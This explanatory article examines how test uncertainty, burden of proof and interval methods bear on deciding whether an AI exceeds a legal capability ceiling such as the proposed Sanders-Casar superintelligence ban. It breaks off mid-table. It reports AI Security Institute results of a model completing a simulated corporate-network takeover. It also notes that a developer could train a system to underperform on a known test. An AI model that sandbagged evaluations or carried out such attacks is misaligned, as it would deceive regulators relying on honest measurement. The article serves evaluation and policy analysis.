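# Statistical uncertainty and burden of proof in determining that an AI exceeds a capability ceiling

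## What has to be decided when an AI is said to exceed a legal ceiling

A capability ceiling is a legal limit that bars anyone from building or releasing an AI system above a stated level of capability, whatever its safeguards. The idea reached legislatures in 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* described the bill as an attempt to put a legal ceiling on how capable AI can become. Britain has an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill that Pinsent Masons reported on in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

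A regulator or court then has to decide whether a particular system is above the limit, mostly from test results, which are uncertain. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about such limits to experts in autumn 2024, and 166 people took part. They generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments and able to account for uncertainty, and that the weaknesses of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. But their agreement doesn't provide a procedure for deciding whether a system exceeds a threshold, which is the difficult part.

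### The ceiling, the true capability and the score

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The ceiling, *c*, is the level set in the law. The true capability is the quantity the ceiling applies to, for instance the share of a whole class of tasks that a system would complete if someone could run it on every task many times. Statisticians often write such an unknown quantity as *θ*. The score is what testers observe. If the system attempts *n* items (single questions or tasks) and passes *x* of them, its score is *x*/*n*.

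A system breaks the law if its true success rate, *θ*, is greater than the ceiling, *c*. Testers can only observe its score on a sample of items, *x*/*n*, and by chance a lawful system can score above *c* or an unlawful one below it.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a finding that a system exceeds the ceiling when it does not. The developer then loses a lawful product and may be punished. A false negative is a finding that a system is below the ceiling when it exceeds it, so what the legislature wanted to prevent goes ahead with official clearance. For a given test, making one error rarer makes the other more common. For example, requiring a higher score before acting protects developers of lawful systems but lets more unlawful systems through.

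Test results often don't settle whether an AI exceeds the ceiling, but the law still requires a decision. Two legal concepts deal with this.

The side that bears the burden of proof must prove its claim, and loses if the evidence falls short. An inconclusive test therefore leaves a system lawful if the government must prove that it exceeds the ceiling, but keeps it off the market if the developer must prove that it does not.

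The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side bearing the burden to win. American courts require proof that a claim is more likely true than not in most civil cases, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction.

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would make someone measure

Before any of this can start, the statute's wording has to make *θ* a definite quantity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how much depends on that wording, because several versions of its central definition are in circulation.

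The most detailed definition comes from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their press release of 23 September 2026, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, words it differently. Reporters shortened the definition further that day, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and in an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes another phrase from Sanders' office. For comparison, the table also includes S. 2938, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 to set up a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI. Its wording here follows Legisletter's *Artificial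 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

| Source of the wording | Comparison with humans | Breadth | Modified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | covered if the change is easy |
| Orlando Advocate, press release | "exceeds" | "most domains" | no mention |
| Roll Call | "exceeds" | "across domains" | no mention |
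| Los Angeles Times | "exceeds" | no mention | no mention |
| Gizmodo | "surpass" | no mention | no mention |
| Legisletter, on S. 2938 | "match or exceed" | "most domains" | self-modification only |

The summary's wording seems to be the older one, since it appears in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), which covers the sponsors' first announcement on 3 September. Either the sponsors narrowed the definition over the next three weeks, or the later release is a loose paraphrase. The difference could decide the case for a developer whose AI is close to the ceiling.

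Take "match or exceed" against "exceeds". Suppose that trained people complete 70% of the tasks in some domain and that a system's true rate is 67%. The system does not exceed human performance. Whether it matches it depends on how large a shortfall still counts as matching: with a tolerance of five percentage points it does, with a tolerance of one point it doesn't. Read with no tolerance at all, "match or exceed" differs from "exceeds" only in the case of an exact tie, which no finite test could detect. So the word "match" does real work only if somebody attaches a margin to it, and none of the wordings contains one. (Drug regulators face the same problem when a company claims that a new medicine is no worse than an old one, and there the trial has to fix the margin in advance.)

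The human side of the comparison is just as unsettled, because all six wordings leave the choice of human benchmark to whoever applies them. The median adult, a working professional and the best specialist in the world would set very different bars for drafting a contract or proving a theorem, and a specialist with a week and a library would set another. Human performance also has to be measured by testing people, so the human figure is an estimate with its own error.

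The verb "exhibits" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a system succeeds once or that it usually succeeds. If a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10% and 20 runs, that chance is about 88%. Such a system would therefore probably exhibit the capability if one success is enough, but would fall far short if the law requires success more than half the time. If one success is enough, the legal result also depends on the number of runs, because a tester who runs enough trials can get a success from almost any system whose *p* is above zero. One success is the right standard for some dangers, such as an attack on a power grid, where a single working attack is enough. Cognitive performance across many domains seems to depend more on what a system usually does, but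 the summary doesn't settle which meaning applies.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" means that testers would have to measure the best system someone could easily make from the one in front of them, for example through further training, better instructions or added software tools. One successful modification shows that the capability is within reach, but no number of failed attempts shows that it is out of reach. A developer who had to prove that its system was under the ceiling would therefore find this clause very hard to satisfy. A regulator who had to prove that the system was over the ceiling would need a limit, in money, working hours or computing power, on what counts as easy.

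Judging breadth means counting domains. "Most domains" requires a complete list of them, and the result depends on how that list is drawn up. A system that outperforms people in five domains out of ten does not do so in most. But if one of those five, such as mathematics, is split into algebra and geometry and the system leads in both, it outperforms people in six out of eleven. "A broad range" needs no complete list, but somebody has to judge how many domains are enough, and four out of ten might be. TechRadar similarly notes that regulators would have to determine when gains across a broad enough range become unacceptable. The summary's "domains or tasks" is looser still, because a single domain such as programming can contain a very wide range of tasks.

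Both of the sponsors' versions also have a second limb, which doesn't depend on comparing scores and covers systems with sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Article II* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It relies on this idea alone. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a definition describes the feared outcome more directly than an average over domains does, but it can't be tested in the ordinary way, because nobody can run the task and count the successes. Testers would have to infer the capability from performance on lesser tasks, and the main dispute would be over how strong that inference is. The treaty avoids part of this difficulty by relying on conduct. AI development that lacks authorisation and breaks the treaty's limits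 "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so an enforcer would not have to prove the aim.

The Sanders and Casar bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each of these is narrower than superintelligence and probably easier to test for, but a ban on them may cover many more systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) claims that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is fairly plausible for the precursor traits, since some deception is enough to satisfy a word like "deceive". The claim that current AI is already superintelligent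 is much easier to defend under a definition that uses "match or exceed" and "a broad range" than under one that uses "exceeds" and "most domains".

### Penalties, status and the missing rule on proof

The consequences of a finding would be severe. Sanders and Casar's bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A new cabinet-level federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to a violation, and that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who "recklessly" break the law.

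The recklessness standard matters when measurements are uncertain. In American criminal law, a reckless person is, roughly, one who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would then probably have to show both that the system was over the ceiling and that the defendant knew there was a serious risk of it. A borderline score weakens the case that the system was over the ceiling but strengthens the case that the people in charge had warning of the risk.

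The bill is not close to becoming law. Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors introduced it on 23 September. Tom's Guide reports that it has not left committee, and the Associated Press, in a story in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the session that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), which covers his Senate speech of 2 December. The definition could change again then.

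The sponsors published the bill text and a section-by-section summary along with the September release. Neither the release nor the one-page summary specifies who would have to prove that a system is or isn't superintelligent, how strong the proof would have to be, which tests would count, or what would happen if two tests disagreed. They do provide for the new agency to establish "clear rules and model review processes", so Congress could be planning to leave these questions to regulators. The answers need not be the same throughout the scheme. An official deciding whether to approve a system before release and a jury deciding whether to send an executive to prison might properly reach different results from the same score.

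### Twenty-four tasks out of forty

A much simpler, hypothetical law makes the measurement problem easier to see. Suppose a legislature forbids any AI system whose true success rate on a defined class of tasks exceeds 50%. This law avoids the arguments over wording. It specifies the class of tasks and what counts as a pass, it sets a number where the real bills compare systems with humans, and it has no clause about modified systems. "Exceeds" means strictly more than 50%, and a success rate already describes what a system usually does.

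A regulator draws 40 tasks at random from the class and runs the system once on each. The system passes 24 of them, so its score *x*/*n* is 24/40, or 60%. The ceiling *c* is 50%, and *θ* remains unknown.

The regulator can argue that the system has broken the law because 60%, the best single estimate of its true rate, is well over the limit. The developer can reply that four fewer passes would have given a lawful score of exactly 50%, and that another draw of 40 tasks could easily have produced that result. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the test, runs from roughly 45% to 75% here and so includes the ceiling. The law as worded does not specify what the regulator should do next.

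## Chance in the score: repeated runs and small sets of test items

Chance affected the regulator's result of 24 passes in 40 tasks in two ways. The same system would probably pass a slightly different number if it repeated the 40 tasks, and a different draw of 40 tasks might have been easier or harder. Repeating the runs reduces only the first source of error, so the two need separate treatment.

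### Why a second run gives a different score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

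In practice, repeated runs often give different results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that rounding is only part of the explanation. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the result for one request can depend on which others share its batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting changes in token probabilities on several kinds of chip. The changes were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where several tokens have similar probabilities.

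A single changed token can change the result of an agentic test, where the AI works through a long task using software tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but at the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different search commands. One run then put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

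The test environment also varies, because tools respond at different speeds and the test infrastructure sometimes breaks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) excluded runs that ended because the account had run out of credit or the test machine had failed. This is reasonable, but a regulator would need to write this rule before seeing any results, because discarding failed runs raises the score.

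Graders can also be inconsistent. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports significant uncertainty when one language model judges another's work. Grading programs are more consistent. Sediqin and colleagues reran theirs five times on the same outputs and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), which combines automatic checks with a model's judgments, the automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance between repeated runs, mainly because the agent sometimes finished a task and sometimes didn't.

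Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest set of measurements of how much scores vary between runs. They tested three openly available models with two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 1.5 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where one combination ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

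Individual results vary much more between runs than an average over 500 tasks does. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a coding model twice at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an office task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. *AgentLens* repeated a test five times and found that the score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

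Results still vary between runs in newer models. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, for models that included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. They also found that a pass on the first run tended to overstate the model's average on that task. Similarly, when a striking result prompts an investigation, a retest should tend to be less impressive even if the system hasn't changed.

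### How the two errors add up

A system passes each item *i* at some rate *p*ᵢ, which might be 95% for an easy item and 5% for a hard one. A single run scores either 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), so its score differs from *p*ᵢ by chance. The average squared difference, called the variance, is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is 0.25 for an item that the system passes half the time, and zero for one that it always passes or always fails.

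Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combined this variation with the variation between items. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Average *K* runs on one item. The chance deviations partly cancel, and their variance falls to *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*.
2. Average that over all the items that could have come up. This gives *W*/*K*, where *W* is the average within-item variance.
3. Add *B*, the between-item variance, which is the variance of the *p*ᵢ around the true overall rate *θ*. The two add because the deviations in a run average to zero whatever the item's difficulty.
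4. Divide by *n*, because the score is the mean of *n* independently drawn items.

The result is:

variance of the score = (1/*n*) × (*B* + *W*/*K*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and describes how far a score typically falls from *θ*. Suppose that *n* is 40, *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.10. For pass/fail items, *B* + *W* equals *θ*(1 − *θ*), so these values fit a system exactly at the 50% ceiling, where *θ*(1 − *θ*) is 0.25.

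| Runs per item (*K*) | Standard error, 40 items drawn from a larger class | Standard error, the same 40 items every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |
| no limit | 6.1 points | 0 |

Going from one run per item to ten costs ten times as much but reduces the standard error in the middle column only from 7.9 points to 6.3. More runs can't bring it below 6.1, because the 40 items might be unusually easy or hard. Running the system once on each of 400 different items takes the same number of runs as running it ten times on each of 40, but reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. Adding items is therefore usually a better use of money for a regulator who can write or buy them.

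Treating ten runs on each of 40 items as 400 independent results understates the uncertainty. Suppose the system passes 240 of the 400 runs. The usual formula with *n* = 400 gives an interval of about 55% to 65%, which is entirely above the ceiling. The correct standard error of 6.3 points gives an interval of about 48% to 72%, which includes the ceiling. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way, and here it would make an inconclusive test look like proof that the system exceeds the ceiling.

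Results from three sources help show whether 0.15 and 0.10 are realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues reran the same 500 tasks, so the spread in their scores reflects *W* alone. Their median standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a *W* of about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²), if chance on one task is independent of chance on another. Two runs of an item disagree with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the *WatchPoint* flip rate of 11.5% implies a *W* of about 0.06. Sediqin and colleagues estimated both quantities for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks, at 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. On 40 tasks like these, the standard error would be 6.8 points with one run each and could not fall below 6.0 however many runs were added, so repeating the runs would reduce it very little.

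Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove *W*, because doing so can turn within-item variance into between-item variance. For example, if a system's success rates on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *B* is 1/12. At temperature 0, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0, which raises *B* to 1/4. The error that repeated runs can't remove then has three times the variance it had before.

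Changing the temperature can also change the model's capability. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0, using the same agent program. A ceiling of 25% would make the model illegal at temperature 1.0 but legal at temperature 0. The test rules therefore have to fix the temperature, presumably at a setting people would use.

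### One named test or ability in general

The right-hand column of the table applies if the law specifies the 40 items themselves. For example, a statute could forbid any system whose true success rate on one published test exceeds 50%. The test would then contain every item that matters, so *B* drops out of the formula and only run-to-run variation remains. Enough runs can make the resulting uncertainty arbitrarily small.

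This would make enforcement much simpler, but it would change what the law prohibits. A legislature worried about superintelligence isn't worried about 40 particular questions, and a developer could train a system to do badly on a known test, or to do well on that test and nothing else. All the definitions circulating for the Sanders and Casar bill refer to human cognitive performance rather than a named test. Under such a law, the test items are only a sample of the relevant tasks, so the score still includes error from the choice of items.

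Miller's formula handles this by treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The regulator in the hypothetical case did draw its tasks at random, but most existing tests contain whatever questions their creators were able to write. For those tests, the formula gives the error for an idealised version whose questions were drawn at random.

As a middle course, a regulator could keep a pool of, say, 500 secret tasks, define the ceiling as a success rate over the whole pool, and draw 40 tasks for each test. The between-item part of the variance then shrinks by the fraction of the pool that the test uses, here 8%. Using half the pool would halve that part, on top of the reduction from having more items.

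### Items that share a source

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and many tests break that assumption. A reading test may include ten questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage could get all ten wrong. Similarly, a mathematics test may contain many versions of one problem with different numbers.

Miller calculated standard errors for three popular tests, with and without an allowance for this. The allowance roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

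By a rule survey statisticians use, if each source supplies *m* items and results from the same source have correlation *ρ*, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Qiu (2026) checked this rule against real test results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. On one of the tests, GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates, the score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals kept almost the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

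Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for these templates, but at only 0.037 for bug-fixing tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose the regulator's 40 tasks came from ten sources, four from each. With *ρ* at 0.74, the standard error would rise from 7.9 points to about 14, as if the test had only 12 independent items. With *ρ* at 0.037, it would rise to 8.3 points, as if there were about 36. Judging a test's precision therefore requires knowing where its items came from as well as how many there are.

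Measuring *ρ* from the test works badly when there are few sources. One standard method, which resamples whole sources, produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates. With 40 bug-fixing tasks from two projects, the intervals contained it 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects.

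Qiu did much better by taking *ρ* from other results on the same kind of test. Intervals widened this way contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. A regulator will usually have results from older systems, so this seems practical. But the correlation varied between the systems tested on SWE-bench, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so a developer could fairly argue that its own system is not typical.

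### Four intervals for 24 passes out of 40

If the regulator draws the tasks independently and runs each once, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a biased coin. The regulator then doesn't need to know *B* and *W* separately, because a single run per item already reflects both. There are several ways to turn the observed score, *p̂* = *x*/*n*, into an interval.

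- The normal interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.
- The Wilson interval contains every value of *θ* for which *p̂* lies within 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*) of *θ*. It calculates the spread from each candidate value of *θ* and not from the observed score.
- The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of *θ* at which the chance of 24 or more passes is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the chance of 24 or fewer is 2.5%.
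- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what was believed about *θ* before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the belief after the test follows a Beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1, here 25 and 17. The interval is the middle 95% of it.

| Method | 24 of 40 | 26 of 40, lower end only | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
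| Normal | 44.8% to 75.2% | 50.2% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 44.6% to 73.7% | 49.5% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 43.3% to 75.1% | 48.3% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 44.5% to 73.7% | 49.4% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

With 24 passes out of 40, the choice of method hardly matters because all four intervals include the 50% ceiling. With 26 passes, the choice could change the conclusion because the normal interval lies just above the ceiling while the other three still include it. With 40 passes, the normal interval has no width, as if 40 tasks could reveal the true rate exactly. The same happens with zero passes, a likely result on tests of dangerous skills.

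Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this five times and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. A 95% normal interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but with 100 items it did so only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results many times, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

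The Bayesian method had an advantage here because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's. Miller recommends the normal interval, but mainly has large tests in mind and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. At that size the methods give nearly the same intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against using the bootstrap on tests that small. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

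Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, which seems right for research. A court might still prefer Clopper-Pearson. The other two perform well on average over many possible true rates, but at some rates their intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, which is easier to defend to a developer whose system is the only one being judged. A regulator should choose the method before the test, or each side will pick the one that suits its case.

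None of the four is reliable when items are clustered. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated this case, and for small tests only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved the right coverage.

### Three runs out of ten, then six

Some real tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 40 items. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

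The newer checkpoint's score of 6 out of 10 is twice the older one's 3 out of 10, but the exact 95% intervals for the two scores overlap over most of their length. The interval is about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and about 26% to 88% for the newer one.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two rates differ, so a direct test is better. Given nine successes in 20 runs, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide them between the two checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, and 62,120 of them give one checkpoint three successes or fewer, so the probability is 37%. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference real, so ten runs of each checkpoint don't show that the newer one is better at this task.

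These results don't show that the two checkpoints are equal either. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and recommend calculating the probability that one system's true rate is higher. If every rate is assumed equally likely beforehand for each checkpoint, there is about a 90% probability that the newer one's true rate is higher. This is compatible with the 37% figure, which is how often equal checkpoints would produce a gap this large. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is further evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

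All of these calculations concern one network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single long task, so in Miller's formula *n* is 1 and *K* is 10. If success rates varied between networks as much as they do between tasks in the earlier example, with *B* at 0.15 and *W* at 0.10, the standard error for networks in general would be 40 percentage points. A thousand more runs would reduce it only to 39. Runs on this range can support a finding about the range itself, but a finding about corporate networks in general would require testing on more networks.

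Counting the 32 steps as separate items wouldn't solve this, because the steps form a chain. A run that gets stuck at step 10 never has a fair attempt at most of the later steps, so the results are strongly dependent. The average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first checkpoint, still measures progress better than the number of finished attacks. AISI also has a larger set of short, separate cyber tasks, but only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more.

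### Succeeding once and succeeding usually

The same ten runs can be enough to support one legal finding but not another. Three finished attacks prove that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint can take over this network, but not that it usually does, since the interval for its success rate, 7% to 65%, includes values well below and well above half. Six finished attacks don't prove that the newer checkpoint usually succeeds either.

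The word "exhibits" in the Sanders and Casar summary leaves open whether a system must be able to do a task or must usually do it. This distinction matters most for systems that succeed rarely. A system with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but about a 1 in 7,000 chance of six or more. Ten runs will therefore probably show that the system can do the task, but almost certainly won't suggest that it usually does.

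For tests with many items, researchers report the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts, called pass@*k*, and the share that it solves in all *k*, called pass^*k*. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both by averaging over every possible set of *k* runs from their ten. The table shows their results for two combinations of model and agent program, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 professional tasks.

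| System and source | Solved at least once in five runs | Average single run | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, Bjarnason and colleagues | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues | 27.6% | 19.3% | 13.8% |

Under a 50% ceiling, DeepSWE-preview would be over the limit if one success in five attempts counts as solving a task, and far below it otherwise. Devstral-2 would exceed the limit on two measures and fall just under it on the third. The measures can differ widely even with three runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 every time.

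Even when one successful attack is enough to do the harm, the right measure depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Pass@*k* describes the danger well if the attacker can retry without being noticed, but the single-run success rate is more accurate if the first failure alerts the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results apply to an attacker who can fail without serious consequences.

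Intervals for pass@*k* are also harder to get right. Qiu applied the correction for shared sources, which had worked for single attempts, to pass@16 on the mathematics problems. With ten templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

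## Item-response models: estimating ability instead of counting correct answers

The regulator's score of 60% would have been higher if the tasks had been easier. School examiners have the same problem when two classes take different exams. They usually address it with an item-response model, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together from the pattern of passes and failures. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems with little data, counts these models among the classic tools for analysing benchmark results.

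### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability *P* that a system passes an item:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is still the system's true capability, but it is now a position on an ability scale instead of a success rate. An item's difficulty, *b*, is a position on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals that difficulty passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly the pass rate changes with ability around that point. A system one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 82% of the time if *a* is 1.5, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, gives all items the same discrimination, usually 1, so they differ only in difficulty.

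An item has negative discrimination when more capable systems fail it more often than weaker ones, which is often a sign that its answer key is wrong. A regulator would want to find such items before a developer's lawyers use them to challenge the result. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies item-response models to this kind of checking.

The formula uses only the difference between *θ* and *b*, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every *a* also leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and a ceiling written as a number on an ability scale has no meaning until the law specifies both.

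### Fitting the model to sixteen results

Suppose four systems each attempt the same four items once.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| System B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| System C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| System D | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| Passes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The usual method, maximum likelihood, looks for the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. In the one-parameter model this happens when the expected number of passes equals the actual number for every system and every item. A program gets there by repeated correction:

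1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0. Every *P* is then 50%, and the model predicts two passes for each system.
2. Correct the abilities. A has one pass more than predicted. Dividing this surplus by the sum of *P*(1 − *P*) over the four items, which is 1, raises A's ability to 1. D falls to −1, while B and C stay at 0.
3. Correct the difficulties. With the new abilities the model predicts two passes on item 1 (0.73 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.27), but there were three. The sum of *P*(1 − *P*) is now 0.89, so the item's difficulty falls by 1/0.89, to −1.12. Item 4 rises to 1.12.
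4. Repeat. The model now predicts about 2.8 passes for A, which moves A's ability up to 1.24.

The corrections shrink with each round. A's ability settles at 1.29, B's and C's at 0, and D's at −1.29. The difficulties settle at −1.29 for item 1, 0 for items 2 and 3, and 1.29 for item 4. The two-parameter model also needs a correction for *a* in each round, and far more data than this.

B and C get the same ability estimate even though B passed the hardest item, because the one-parameter model ranks systems that take the same items by how many they pass. The two-parameter model gives more weight to passes on more discriminating items. Estimating ability is most useful when systems take different items. Suppose system E takes only items 1 and 2, system F takes only items 3 and 4, and each passes one. Both score 50%, but E's estimated ability is −0.65 and F's is 0.65.

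### Precision near the top of the scale

The precision of an ability estimate follows from the same formula. The variable *x* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

1. The slope of the log-probability of one result, as *θ* changes, is *a*(*x* − *P*). A pass pulls the estimate up and a failure pulls it down.
2. The variance of *x* is *P*(1 − *P*), so the variance of this pull is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).
3. *P* rises with *θ* at the rate *aP*(1 − *P*), so the pull weakens at the rate *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), the same quantity. Its sum over all items is the information, *I*.
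4. The error in the estimate is roughly the total pull at the true *θ* divided by the rate at which it weakens. Its variance is therefore *I*/*I*², or 1/*I*, and the standard error is 1/√*I*.

In the small table, A's standard error is about 1.24, almost as large as its ability estimate of 1.29. The next table shows a more realistic test, with 40 independent items that all have *a* = 1.5 and known difficulties.

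| Pass rate on each item | Information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of the percentage score |
|---|---|---|---|
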